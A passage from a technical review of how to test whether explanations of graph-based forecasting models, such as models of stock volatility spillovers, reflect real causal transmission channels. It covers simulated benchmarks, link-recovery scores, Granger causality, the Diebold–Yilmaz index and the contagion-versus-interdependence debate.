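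Azzolin, Longa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for graphs. They prove that scores can differ as much as the scale allows when the permitted changes differ. In their experiment, the ranking of three models by sufficiency changed with the type of alteration. The gaps between the top two models were no larger than the variation between seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment.

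Most of these tests work for forecasting with little change. Infidelity already uses a squared numerical difference, and the random baseline, repeated runs and randomised weights do not depend on the type of output. For EST and robust fidelity, the absolute change in the forecast replaces the change in class or probability. The published scores are less transferable, because the graph experiments in this section used data such as molecules, images, ratings and artificial graphs rather than forecasts from a network observed over time.

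Data of that kind also require more care with sample sizes. Testing an explanation on two consecutive days of volatility is nearly the same as testing it once, so 500 days provide much less evidence than 500 separate graphs. Di Mauro and colleagues averaged over graphs first and treated only the ten training seeds as independent. A forecaster can do the same and also compare whole blocks of dates, keeping calm and crisis periods separate. An explanation that beats random subgraphs only in March 2020 may be faithful only for that month.

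## Test the methods where the true connections are known

An analyst can use simulated data to test whether the model has learned the true connections, because the analyst chooses those connections. Faithfulness tests cannot show this, and real data rarely can, because nobody knows the true connections between, say, 465 stocks. To run the test, the analyst specifies a network, generates series from it, and trains the forecaster on those series with a graph that contains every possible link. The analyst then explains the forecasts and checks whether the highest-ranked links are in the original network.

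The result holds only for data that resemble the simulation. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) used artificial gene data to compare ways of scoring a model's components. Shapley values matched the true ranking of interactions much better than scores for one component at a time (correlations of 0.79 versus 0.41). But the paper built its own theoretical assumptions into the generator, so the experiments confirm only internal consistency, as it acknowledges. A spillover study would have the same problem if it simulated stocks with no market-wide shocks.

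### How to score the recovered links

Precision is the share of selected links that are true, and recall is the share of true links that are selected. Both depend on how many links the analyst selects, so most studies report an area under a curve, which covers every cut-off. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true link ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so it is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, and for a random ranking it roughly equals the share of possible links that are true.

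The AUROC can be high even when the ranking is of little use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible links are true, and 90 false links rank above all of them. The true links still rank above the other 900 false links, so the AUROC is 900/990, or about 0.91. But precision never exceeds 10%, because the first 90 links selected are all false and only 10 true ones can follow. *CausalDynamics* (Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues, 2025) recommends the AUPRC for sparse networks for this reason.

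### Two ways to miss the true network

A low score may mean that the explainer has described the model incorrectly, or that the model has learned something other than the true network, in which case even a correct explanation will miss the true links. To tell these apart, the analyst can change one source at a time in the trained model's input and record how far the forecast moves. Comparing these movements with the explainer's scores tests the explainer, and comparing them with the simulator's response to the same changes tests the model.

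In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), shifting each input of a time-series transformer, a forecasting network built on attention, by one standard deviation changed the forecasts in close proportion to the gradient scores, especially on linear data. The paper calls interventions a gold standard for causal relationships, but these interventions changed only the model's inputs. They show that the gradients describe the model well, but not whether the model has learned the real system's connections.

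*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) describes a model that learned the wrong relationships. The model predicts how an agent's actions change its surroundings, which include distractors that the actions don't affect but that move together with the variables they do. Selecting variables by the model's gradients picked roughly as many distractors as true variables, for an F1 score of 0.44 to 0.50. A better explanation method would not have helped, because the model itself relied on the correlation.

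### Explainers differ in the signals they find

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) compared four explainers on planted signals that imitate patterns of gene activity. They trained GNNs to classify graphs of 8 to 12 nodes, with one number per node. The class depended on a single node in the "needle" task, on a central node and its neighbours in the hub task, and on five connected nodes with equal weight in the pathway task. In the cascade task, it depended on five nodes whose weights rose from 0.5 to 1.5.

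Gradients did best on the needle, ranking the right node first in all 20 test graphs. GNNExplainer did so in 90%, and both integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (the family that includes GNN-LRP) did so in 70%. The order reversed for signals spread over several nodes. The table shows the share of each method's total attribution that fell on the planted nodes.

| Signal | Gradients | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation |
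|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On pathways and cascades, gradients and GNNExplainer did little better than an equal split across all 12 nodes, which would put 0.42 of the attribution on the five planted ones. However, GNNExplainer always ranked a planted node first in the pathway task. This fits its method, which searches for a few nodes that are sufficient for the prediction rather than all the nodes that contribute to it. An analyst who suspects that stress came from a whole sector should therefore prefer integrated gradients, while gradients may be enough to find one bank in trouble.

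The models classified the test graphs perfectly, and Higgins and colleagues conclude that the differences come from the explainers. That is right for comparisons between explainers of the same model, but each pathway node probably carried enough information to identify the class. A model could therefore classify perfectly without using every planted node, and a faithful explainer would miss the unused ones. In a separate experiment, the needle models were only about 80% accurate, and four versions of relevance propagation ranked the right node first in only about 30% of graphs, though some of that drop may come from the models.

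These tasks are also simpler than forecasting. The class depended only on the values at certain nodes, so the tasks tested whether explainers find the right nodes, not the right links. The cascade was a pattern in a single snapshot and did not unfold over time.

Some methods do better in simulations because they are given some of the true connections. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) simulated gene activity from a known regulatory network and trained a neural network to predict how far each cell had developed. Its new method identified the genes driving each stage better than ordinary integrated gradients did. However, the method takes the regulatory network as an input, and someone tracing spillovers is still trying to find the equivalent network for their own variables.

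### Can training a forecaster reveal the network?

In *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, Sultan and Ombao (2025) argue that a network trained only to forecast several series together can learn which series Granger-cause which others. To test a link from series $i$ to series $j$, they run the trained network on held-out data with and without the past values of $i$, and compare the errors for $j$. They repeat this many times, each time switching off a different random part of the hidden layers. One version of the link's score is the share of repetitions in which removing $i$ increases the error.

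Sultan and Ombao tried this on systems of three series with 1,000 time steps. The AUROC was 1.00 for the fork, where A affects B and C, and for the collider, where A and B both affect C. It was 0.88 for the chain, where A affects B and B affects C, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over three datasets. They also report success on a chaotic system with 20 variables, but from only two runs.

The fork result is encouraging because the method did not find a link between B and C, which move together without affecting each other. This was possible because A was in the data. The score also has a weakness, because it counts how often the error increases but not by how much. A tiny increase that appears in every repetition therefore gets the highest possible score.

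Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, started with a similar hope and gave it up. Their forecaster compresses all the variables into a short list of numbers with a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, processes the list, and expands it into a forecast with a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. They took the strength of each link from

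$$S = |W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}|$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from $j$ to $i$. In early experiments with Mamba, a recent neural network for sequences, this seemed to recover true networks reliably. They then added controls.

A linear model with the same bottleneck did as well as or better than the neural network on all six simulated datasets. Lasso, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, did better still. In simulations with 20 variables, its AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.73 for the bottleneck model.

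The clearest comparison used Lorenz-96, a chaotic system whose variables are arranged in a ring and each respond to a few nearby ones. The Mamba model had an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.979 for simple two-variable Granger tests, 0.974 for Lasso, and 0.986 for PCMCI, which tests whether two series are still related at some lag after controlling for other relevant past values.

Another claim was that the bottleneck model gained more than Lasso from data in which the experimenters had disturbed some variables. This held in all 12 configurations, with $p < 10^{-5}$ over 20 seeds. But the disturbed data had been added to the original data, so the model also had more data to learn from. Running more seeds made the result look more certain without exposing this flaw. Compared with an undisturbed dataset of the same total size, the disturbed data raised the bottleneck model's AUROC by only 0.03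 to 0.05. Granger tests gained as much or more, up to 0.095. When the experimenters held a variable constant instead of replacing it with random noise, the bottleneck model's advantage over Lasso nearly disappeared.

Lade and colleagues also show that, outside simulations, the ranking of methods can depend on which links are counted as true. Their climate data included two El Niño indices that measure the same physical signal with opposite signs. Granger tests ranked first of six methods when the links between these indices were counted as true, but last without those links, when the Mamba model ranked first. A stock network that includes two share classes of one company has the same problem.

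The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they extract the links differently. Sultan and Ombao measure how the error changes when a series is missing, which is close to the definition of predictive dependence. The other study uses the product of two weight matrices, which leaves out everything the network does between them. This may be why Mamba scored 0.52 on a three-variable chaotic system where the linear model, which has no intermediate computation, scored 0.94. The negative result could therefore be partly due to how the links were extracted from the model.

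It can't be the whole explanation, because the model had also learned less. In 48 runs on short series, with 150 or 300 time steps and 10 or 20 variables, the best simple baseline always forecast better than the bottleneck model. The three-series systems of Sultan and Ombao had more time steps and far fewer variables, but their scores have no simple baseline for comparison. Since two-variable Granger tests reach 0.979 on Lorenz-96, a high score on an easy system doesn't show that a neural forecaster is needed. Prediction can reveal predictive dependence, but an analyst should measure that dependence through forecast errors and run Lasso and Granger tests on the same data.

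### Accurate forecasts that bypass the graph

A model can also forecast well without using the connections. In *Forecasting Is Not Attribution*, Wang and Liu (2026) study this problem in marketing mix models, which forecast sales and estimate how much each advertising channel contributed. In their system, an encoder learns a graph of which variables influence which, and a decoder uses the graph to forecast. The decoder can instead rely on past sales, so an accurate forecast does not show that the graph is correct.

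They simulated data from known graphs and trained the same type of decoder with different graphs. To measure which connections each decoder used, they replaced one variable's history at a time and recorded how much the forecasts for the other variables changed. They ranked the connections by the size of these changes and compared the ranking with the true graph, using an AUPRC rescaled so that 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. The table shows averages over 10 seeds.

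| Graph given to the decoder | Squared forecast error | Agreement with true graph |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.004 | 0.807 |
| Learned graph, only edges that recur | 0.004 | 0.091 |
| No edges | 0.004 | −0.005 |
| All possible edges | 0.004 | −0.047 |

The errors are the same in every row, so an analyst could not use forecast accuracy to choose the right graph. The first check recommended earlier, a comparison with a no-edge model, would have given the analyst a warning before any explanation. It would not have shown that the connections were absent, since the simulation did contain them.

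In a second simulated dataset, the encoder ranked the possible links moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.75. But its scores were so high that a cut-off of 0.5 kept all 110 links. With this full graph, the decoder's agreement with the truth was −0.044. Wang and Liu then gave the same decoder the true graph without retraining it, and agreement rose to 0.894. They conclude that the decoder can use a correct graph and that selecting the links remains unsolved. Selecting them by forecast error did not work. The most accurate model on this dataset, which learned the graph and the forecaster together, had an agreement of −0.051.

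The jump to 0.894 is less impressive than it looks because the decoder can pass information between variables only along the edges it receives. The true graph therefore blocks most false connections, whatever the decoder has learned. An untrained decoder given the true graph might also score well, so testing one would be a useful control.

### Why the best graph for forecasting can omit true links

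The graph that forecasts best may differ from the true one, even when other variables improve the forecast. In *Causal Local States*, Braun, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) select neighbours purely by how much they improve the forecast. For each node, their method ranks the other nodes with a measure of directed dependence and finds the smallest top-ranked group that forecasts nearly as well as larger groups. It then drops members whose removal barely worsens the forecast. The method leaves out the node's own past during selection, because a past that predicts the node well would hide the neighbours' contribution.

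In a Lorenz-96 system with 40 variables, each variable has three true sources. The method found all three in all 10 runs, but it selected an average of 8.25 sources per variable, so recall was 100% and precision was about 36%. Its forecasts stayed accurate for about as long as those made with the true graph (5.31 and 5.18 units of the system's natural time scale, with standard deviations above 0.6). Most of the extra sources were close neighbours on the ring of variables, which carry information about the true sources.

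The method can also drop true links. Braun and colleagues consider a group of sources that move in step, like the two banks with identical volatility described earlier. Every link from the group may be real, but one member is enough to make the forecast.

The sources don't even have to be identical. Suppose a stock's volatility truly depends on two banks:

$$y = 0.3\,x_2 + 0.3\,x_3 + \text{noise}, \qquad x_3 = x_2 + d$$

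where the noise has a variance of 1 and $d$ is a small independent difference with a variance of 0.01. A model without bank 3 can use $0.6\,x_2$ instead. It then misses only $0.3\,d$, which adds $0.09 \times 0.01 = 0.0009$ to the squared error. Including bank 3 means estimating another coefficient, and in a linear regression on 500 days this adds about $1/500 = 0.002$. The model with the missing link therefore forecasts slightly better on average. With enough data the advantage would reverse, but crises are short.

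True links also differ in how much they affect the forecasts. When Braun and colleagues removed single edges from a simulated model of the British power grid, some removals worsened the forecasts for many nodes and others for only a few. With a forecaster designed for this type of system, their method recovered 96% of the grid's links and wrongly included 1.9% of the absent ones. The grid has 330 directed links among 14,280 possible ones, so those rates imply roughly 260 false links and about 317 true ones, although Braun and colleagues call the reconstruction almost exact.

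### Compare the model with a simulator and an untrained copy

*Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the explainer and the model separately, and checks whether training produced the result. Its four models forecast water levels in drainage networks from past levels and from planned or predicted rain, storm surge, tides and gate operations. One is a GNN with GraphSAGE layers, the type used in Wade's stock models. The other three include equations for the flow of water.

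Shapley values explain a forecast peak by dividing it among rain, surge and tide. The three drivers have only eight combinations, so the calculation is exact, and a check confirmed that the parts add up to the model's forecast. This shows only that the attribution is faithful to the model.

A simulated coastal network with 209 nodes was used to test whether the model correctly captures how the water responds to changes. Each pair of simulator runs had identical histories and one future difference, such as an extra 25 mm of rain, and the same change was made in the models' inputs. The table shows the median ratio of the model's response to the simulator's, where 1 is ideal.

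| Change | GNN | Neural network with physics branch | Water balance with neural correction | Water balance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm more rain | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Sea level 30 cm higher at the outlet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gate, weir or pump held open or closed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All four models learned most of the response to rain but almost none of the response to the sea. In the simulator, the higher sea level pushed water back up the network, while in the models the effect faded just past the outlet. The GNN's failure is partly due to message passing, which carries the signal only one step per layer. But the water-balance models also failed to respond, even though they can reach nearly every affected node. This kind of failure matters most for spillovers because the missing response travels from node to node.

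These differences did not show up in forecast accuracy. The first two models in the table were almost equally accurate, but when given extra rain, the GNN predicted a lower peak in about a fifth of the cases where the simulated peak rose. The model with the physics branch made this mistake a tenth as often.

The last comparison uses untrained copies of each model, as in the randomised-weight test described earlier. With a simulator, the analyst can also check whether training brought the explanation closer to the truth. On the simulated network, the trained models' rankings of where rain matters most correlated with the simulator's at least twice as strongly as the untrained copies' rankings did. Much of that agreement therefore came from training. In the real canals of Miami-Dade County, however, untrained copies with a physics branch gave tidal stations about as much surge attribution as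 the trained models did, so a sensible-looking map of surge effects there would not be evidence of learning.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to replace the simulator with observed data. They checked whether the change a model predicts when actual rain replaces forecast rain matches the change in the observed outcome. They tested this check on deliberately wrong models, which received only half of each change or its reverse. The looser version passed every model that received half the change and one that received the reverse. The stricter version passed the GNN for rain but rejected both water-balance models, although these matched the simulator's rain response more closely than the GNN did. They therefore grade the explanations for the real regions "not checkable".

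### Two public test beds

An analyst can use ready-made simulations from CausalDynamics, a collection by Herdeanu and colleagues that contains 5,342 networks with known links. The simplest 585 come from chaotic systems with three variables. Another 4,745 connect 3, 5 or 10 such systems or periodic signals, with optional noise, delays and hidden common causes. The remaining 12 come from simplified climate models.

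Standard methods for finding causal links did poorly on it. On the default ten-node systems, the best AUROC was 0.69 and the best AUPRC was 0.36. CUTS+ uses a message-passing GNN, so it is the closest to the forecasters discussed here. It had an AUROC of 0.50 and an AUPRC of 0.16, about what a random ranking would get. With hidden common causes, the best AUROC fell to 0.57. On a simulated El Niño system, every method had an AUPRC of 0.81 but an AUROC of about 0.50. The AUPRC is high only because most possible links in that system are true, so each score should be reported with the value for a random ranking.

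*TimeGraph* (Ferdous, Hossain and Gani, 2025) offers smaller systems that are better for finding out why a method fails. Each dataset comes in two versions, with and without a hidden variable that affects several of the others. Other versions add trends, seasons, irregular timing or missing data. The paper's tests used four variables and 500 time steps. On linear data with Gaussian noise, PCMCI+, a later version of PCMCI, found every true link and no false ones. With the hidden variable, its recall fell to 67% and its precision to 50%. On data with quadratic and cubic effects, it found none of the true links even without a hidden variable. Each network has only nine true links, so one link changes recall by 11 percentage points, and small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

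Both collections were designed for methods that output a network directly, but they can also test a forecaster and its explainer. The analyst trains the GNN on the complete graph and ranks the links by their average absolute attribution over the test period. Running this on both versions of a TimeGraph dataset shows how many false links appear when a driver is missing from the data.

Neither collection closely resembles a stock market. A model of hundreds of persistent series needs testing on a simulation of similar size, with persistence and common movement estimated from the real data. The analyst can then plant a few links of known strength and measure how strong a link must be for the explainer to rank it above false ones.

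## Decide whether a model's channel is a real transmission channel

With real banks, road sensors or regions, an explanation may pass every faithfulness test without showing that a shock would travel along the links it highlights. The main reason is that a shock that hits several variables at once can make a model rely on a link that does not exist.

### A faithful explanation of a link that does not exist

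Suppose that news about interest rates, $z$, affects bank B's volatility today and bank A's tomorrow:

$$B_t = z_t + e_t, \qquad A_{t+1} = z_t + u_{t+1}$$

Here $e$ is specific to B and $u$ to A. All three are independent of each other and from day to day, with mean 0 and variance 1. Both volatilities are measured as deviations from their averages. The covariance between $A_{t+1}$ and $B_t$ is 1 and the variance of $B_t$ is 2, so the best linear forecast is $\hat{A}_{t+1} = 0.5\,B_t$. Its variance is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, which is 25% of A's variance of 2.

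The edge from B to A would pass all the checks in the earlier sections. Removing it and retraining the model raises the squared error from 1.5 to 2. An attribution method assigns the whole forecast to B, and deleting B changes the forecast exactly as the attribution implies. But the edge reflects predictive dependence, not a causal spillover. If a fault in B's trading system raises $e$ by 1 and leaves $z$ unchanged, the forecast for A rises by 0.5 but A's volatility does not change.

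Adding $z$ to the model would reduce the weight on B to zero. In practice, the analyst has only an imperfect measure of the common shock, such as a market index equal to $z$ plus noise. If the noise has a variance of 1, the weight on B falls only to 1/3. Even with a noise variance of 0.1, the weight is 1/12, which could easily be statistically significant in a long dataset. Controlling for the market therefore weakens false links but may not remove them.

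*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) explains forecasts for 174,685 series of grocery sales. In a random sample of 30 series, masking inputs in order of their attribution moved the forecasts faster than masking them in random order ($p < 0.001$). Yet Kechyn states that a large attribution to promotions shows only that the model relies on the promotion data, not that promotions cause sales.

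### Missing nodes, coarse sampling and similar neighbours

The news in the example is a node missing from the graph. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2022) describes the same pattern in ecology, where an unobserved variable affects one species after one time step and another after two. The first species then helps predict the second, although neither affects the other.

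Measurement error in a node causes a similar problem. If C affects A only through B, and the data on B are noisy, C's past still helps to forecast A after the model has used B's past, so the model shows a direct link from C to A that does not exist. This matters especially for volatility, which has to be estimated because it cannot be observed directly.

Data sampled too infrequently can hide the order of events. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) notes that rain can reach the streams of a small catchment within hours, so daily data show the rain and its effect on the streams on the same day. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) gives an example in which X affects Y one second later and Y affects X a second after that. With readings every two seconds, X and Y appear to affect each other simultaneously. Stocks can react to each other within minutes, so a model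 of daily volatility may capture only the end of the process.

Time differences between stock markets can even reverse the apparent order. If news breaks after Tokyo has closed and while New York is open, it affects New York's volatility today and Tokyo's tomorrow. A daily model will show New York leading Tokyo, even if the news began in Japan.

Neighbours that resemble each other create what the economist Charles Manski called the reflection problem in 1993. When the members of a group behave alike, they may be influencing one another, responding to one another's characteristics, or sharing an environment. Suppose that a bank's volatility $y_i$ depends on its own property lending $x_i$, the average volatility of its group $\bar{y}$, and the group's average property lending $\bar{x}$:

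$$y_i = x_i + \beta\,\bar{y} + \delta\,\bar{x}$$

If volatility spreads between banks, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, averaging over the group gives $\bar{y} = 2\bar{x}$, so $y_i = x_i + \bar{x}$. If volatility does not spread but investors worry about the group's lending, with $\beta = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, the result is again $y_i = x_i + \bar{x}$. The data are identical in the two cases, but a central bank that reduced the volatility of one bank's shares would reduce volatility at the other banks only in the first case.

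A sparse graph can help separate the cases. If C is a neighbour of B but not of A, C's lending can affect A only through B, so it gives the analyst a source of variation in B's volatility. This fails when nearly every pair has an edge, as in Wade's graph for the Covid crash. It also fails when the modeller links stocks because they move together, since neighbours then resemble each other by construction.

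### When Granger causality supports a causal reading

Granger causality, introduced earlier as a reduction in forecast error, has a standard test. The analyst fits two regressions with $Q$ lags,

$$A_t = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \alpha_q A_{t-q} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad A_t = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \alpha_q A_{t-q} + \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \beta_q B_{t-q} + \varepsilon_t$$

and checks whether the second fits better than chance would explain, usually with an F-test on the coefficients $\beta_q$. The conditional version adds the pasts of all the other observed variables to both regressions. In the example of the two banks, B passes both versions, because $z$ is not among the observed variables.

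The result supports a causal reading only under further assumptions. Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, list those they need to interpret the graph that their forecasting model learns:

- No unobserved variable affects two or more of the observed ones. The usual name for this is causal sufficiency.
- Every effect takes at least one time step.
- Real effects do not cancel out exactly.
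- The relationships stay the same throughout the sample and reach back only a limited number of steps.
- Every combination of values is possible, so no variable is an exact function of the others.

Without the last assumption, the test can miss a real link. In an example from Yuan and Shou, two variables copy each other's previous value. Each variable's own value two steps earlier already determines its current value, so the test finds no link in either direction.

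Causal sufficiency is the hardest assumption to defend. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) describes it as what connects a statement about prediction to one about mechanisms. When Muhammad and colleagues hid a common cause in simulated linear data, their model gave inflated scores to links between the variables that cause affected. Hiding a common cause made little difference on the Lorenz-96 system, so the effect depends on the system.

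No test on the same data can establish whether a model's channel is a real transmission channel, because different systems can generate data with identical statistics, as *One Thing Leads to Another* explains. *Identification of interacting neural populations* is stricter and accepts evidence of causation only when a hidden common cause is highly improbable, as when an experimenter assigns the values at random.

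Expectations also undermine the rule that causes come before effects. In a model of the US economy, Kim, Qu and Perron (2026), in *sysbreak*, found that house prices did not Granger-cause output at the 5% level before 1985 ($p = 0.088$) but did afterwards ($p = 0.005$). An earlier study took a similar finding to mean that house prices had come to affect the economy more strongly, which may be right. But buyers who expect higher incomes can also bid up prices before output rises, in which case prices would predict growth without causing it. Stock prices depend on expectations even more than house prices.

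The test can also miss real links, because it usually compares squared errors. If a source changes only how uncertain the target is, the best point forecast stays the same. On simulated links of this kind, the model of Muhammad and colleagues scored an AUROC of 1.000 when it forecast both the mean and the variance. When it was trained on squared error, it scored 0.521, about the same as guessing. A model of stock returns could therefore miss a volatility spillover that a model of volatility would find.

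### What the Diebold–Yilmaz index measures

Several of the stock market forecasters described earlier take their graph from the Diebold–Yilmaz index. The index starts from a vector autoregression (VAR), a linear model that forecasts each variable from the recent values of all of them. The part of a new value that the VAR fails to predict is called an innovation. The share of variable $i$'s forecast error variance over $H$ steps that comes from innovations in variable $k$ is

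$$\theta_{ik}(H) = \frac{\sigma_{kk}^{-1}\sum_{s=0}^{H-1}\big(\iota_i^\top \Psi_s \Sigma\, \iota_k\big)^2}{\sum_{s=0}^{H-1}\iota_i^\top \Psi_s \Sigma\, \Psi_s^\top \iota_i}$$

The matrix $\Psi_s$ holds the response of every variable $s$ steps after an innovation, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the innovations, $\sigma_{kk}$ is the variance of the $k$-th one, and $\iota_i$ is a vector that picks out variable $i$. The shares for one variable need not sum to 1, so the analyst divides each by their sum to get $\tilde\theta_{ik}$. The total index for $N$ variables is

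$$S(H) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i \neq k} \tilde\theta_{ik}(H)$$

For banks A and B, the VAR is $A_{t+1} = 0.5\,B_t + v_{t+1}$, and B is unpredictable. The innovations in A and B are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.5 and 2. Two days ahead, the error variance for A is $1.5 + 0.25 \times 2 = 2$, and B accounts for 0.5 of it, or 25%. A accounts for none of B's error variance. The total index is 12.5%, all of it from B to A.

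The calculation is correct, but the innovation in B is $z + e$, where $z$ is news that affects A and $e$ is a disturbance that doesn't. A causal interpretation requires isolating the shock that began at B, which is $e$ alone. The VAR can't separate $e$ from $z$ because its residual for B captures only their sum.

Correlation between same-day innovations is a second problem. Suppose variables A and B have no lagged effects on each other, and their innovations have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Each variable's own share is 1 and the other's is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Rescaling the shares to sum to 1 makes the other's share $0.25/1.25$, so the index is 20% even though nothing passes from one day to the next. An older method, the Cholesky decomposition, requires the analyst to rank the variables and attributes the shared part to the first. It gives a 25% spillover from A to B if A is ranked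 first, and from B to A if B is.

In *On the Past, Present, and Future of the Diebold-Yilmaz Approach* (2022), Diebold and Yilmaz recall that they began with the ranked version and later moved to the formula above, which needs no ranking. They describe the measure as "intentionally reduced-form", meaning many underlying structures could produce the same values. They also replaced the words "contagion" and "spillover" with "connectedness" because researchers disagreed about what the older terms meant. Some users are less careful; for example, *Global Stock Market Volatility Forecasting Incorporating Dynamic Graphs and All Trading Days* describes spillovers as changes in one market that cause changes in others.

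Kim and colleagues show how much of the index can come from correlated innovations. They studied monthly inflation in Canada, the UK, the euro area and the US, and estimated from the data when the relationships changed. The last column of the table gives the index with all lagged effects set to zero, which leaves only the correlation between innovations.

| Period | Index | Index without lagged effects |
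|---|---|---|
| 1973 to 1983 | 17.8 | 8.1 |
| 1983 to 1991 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| 1991 to 1999 | 19.3 | 9.5 |
| 1999 to 2007 | 40.9 | 39.1 |

The spillover index doubled in 1999, and about 96% of the later value comes from simultaneous movements. Kim and colleagues see this as consistent with closer economic integration, but larger movements in world energy prices could produce the same pattern. A VAR fitted to the whole sample without breaks gave an index of 47.4, higher than in any of the four periods, so pooling periods with different relationships can by itself exaggerate spillovers.

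### Contagion or interdependence

A rise in correlation during a crisis looks like evidence that trouble is spreading, but correlation also depends on volatility. Suppose stock B affects stock A through a link that never changes, $A = 0.2\,B + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has a variance of 0.96. When B has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.20. If B's variance rises to 9 in a crisis, the correlation becomes

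$$\frac{0.2 \times 3}{\sqrt{0.04 \times 9 + 0.96}} = 0.52$$

With Wade's cut-off of 0.30, this pair would be unconnected in the calm period and connected in the crisis. Higher volatility alone could therefore explain some of the edges that appeared in Wade's graph during the Covid crash.

Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, corrected for this effect. They define contagion as a significant increase in co-movement after a shock to one country, and interdependence as strong links that exist at all times. If $\rho^*$ is the correlation in the crisis and $\delta$ is the proportional increase in the variance of the market where the crisis began, the corrected correlation is

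$$\rho = \frac{\rho^*}{\sqrt{1 + \delta\,(1 - \rho^{*2})}}$$

With $\rho^* = 0.52$ and $\delta = 8$, this gives back 0.20. Forbes and Rigobon applied the correction to the US stock market crash of 1987, the Mexican devaluation of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997. They found evidence of contagion in several countries before the correction and virtually none after it.

The correction assumes that the shock starts in a known market, that the other market does not affect the first, and that no common shock moves both. Those assumptions are in dispute when someone claims a spillover. *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, Rigobon's later review for the Bank of England, identifies feedback between markets and omitted variables as the two sources of bias, and adds that changing volatility makes both biases vary over time. So the 1999 result undermines the argument that rising correlations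 show contagion, but it is weaker evidence that contagion did not occur.

Some researchers define contagion as only the correlation that economic fundamentals do not explain, but they disagree about which fundamentals to include. In *International Equity Markets Interdependence*, Bua and Trecroci (2017) use changes in volatility to separate common shocks from country-specific ones. They found that long spells of high volatility always coincided with economic slowdowns, which suggests that common shocks account for much of what looks like contagion.

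In a graph model, an edge's attribution can rise in a crisis without the edge becoming a stronger channel. In a linear model, the attribution rises whenever the source moves further from its baseline, even if the weight stays the same.

### Split the response to one identified shock

*Transmission Channel Analysis in Dynamic Models* (Wegner, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) begins with a shock whose origin the analyst has already established. Economists measure the shock's total effect with an impulse response, the change it causes in each variable at each later date. Transmission channel analysis splits that response into parts that travel along different paths.

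The analyst first puts the variables in an order and writes each one in terms of those before it, all earlier dates, and the shocks. The result is a directed acyclic graph, a set of one-way edges with no loops. If $x$ lists every variable at every date and $\varepsilon$ lists the shocks,

$$x = Bx + \Omega\varepsilon, \qquad x = (I - B)^{-1}\Omega\varepsilon = (I + B + B^2 + \dots)\,\Omega\varepsilon$$

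Here $B$ contains the weights of the edges between variables, and $\Omega$ contains the weights of the edges from shocks to variables. The power $B^k$ adds up the effects of all $k$-step paths between variables, and the sum over powers is finite because the graph has no loops. A transmission channel is a chosen set of paths. The effect of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the effect of a channel is the sum of the effects of its paths.

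Suppose a fraud at bank C raises its volatility by 1. The edge weights are 0.5 from C to B, 0.4 from B to A, 0.2 from C to A, and 0.1 from the shock directly to A.

| Path | Effect on A |
|---|---|
| Shock → C → B → A | 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Shock → C → A | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Shock → A | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.5 |

The channel through B accounts for 0.2 of the total 0.5, or 40%. These paths differ from the walks scored inside a forecasting model, which begin with input data and describe only the order of computation.

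The analyst needs to identify only the one shock, because only the edges that leave it are causal effects. The edges between variables are predictions. This makes the method much easier to apply, but it limits what a channel means, as a same-day version of the first example shows. Let $A = z$ and $B = z + e$, and let the identified shock be $e$, which never affects A. With B placed before A, the best prediction of A is $0.5\,B$, and the graph has three edges:

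$$e \to B = 1, \qquad B \to A = 0.5, \qquad e \to A = -0.5$$

The channel through B has an effect of 0.5 and the direct path has an effect of −0.5, so the total is correctly zero. If A is placed before B, no path leads from B to A and the channel does not exist. An analyst who reported only the channel through B would claim a spillover that never happens. Analysts should report the total response first and state the ordering with every channel. Wegner and colleagues call the ordering the researcher's choice and give conditions under which it makes no difference.

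In Wegner and colleagues' applications, the method is most useful for comparing shocks. They find that two well-known measures of US monetary policy shocks work through different channels, one mainly through the policy interest rate on the day and the other mainly through other routes. They conclude that the two cannot be measuring the same shock.

Dufour and Wang (2026), in *Transmission channels, dynamic mediation, and higher-order impulse responses*, divide the same total response by variable instead of by path. The contribution of an intermediate variable, or mediator, is a sum of products:

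$$\text{contribution} = \sum_{\text{dates}} \text{exposure} \times \text{propagation}$$

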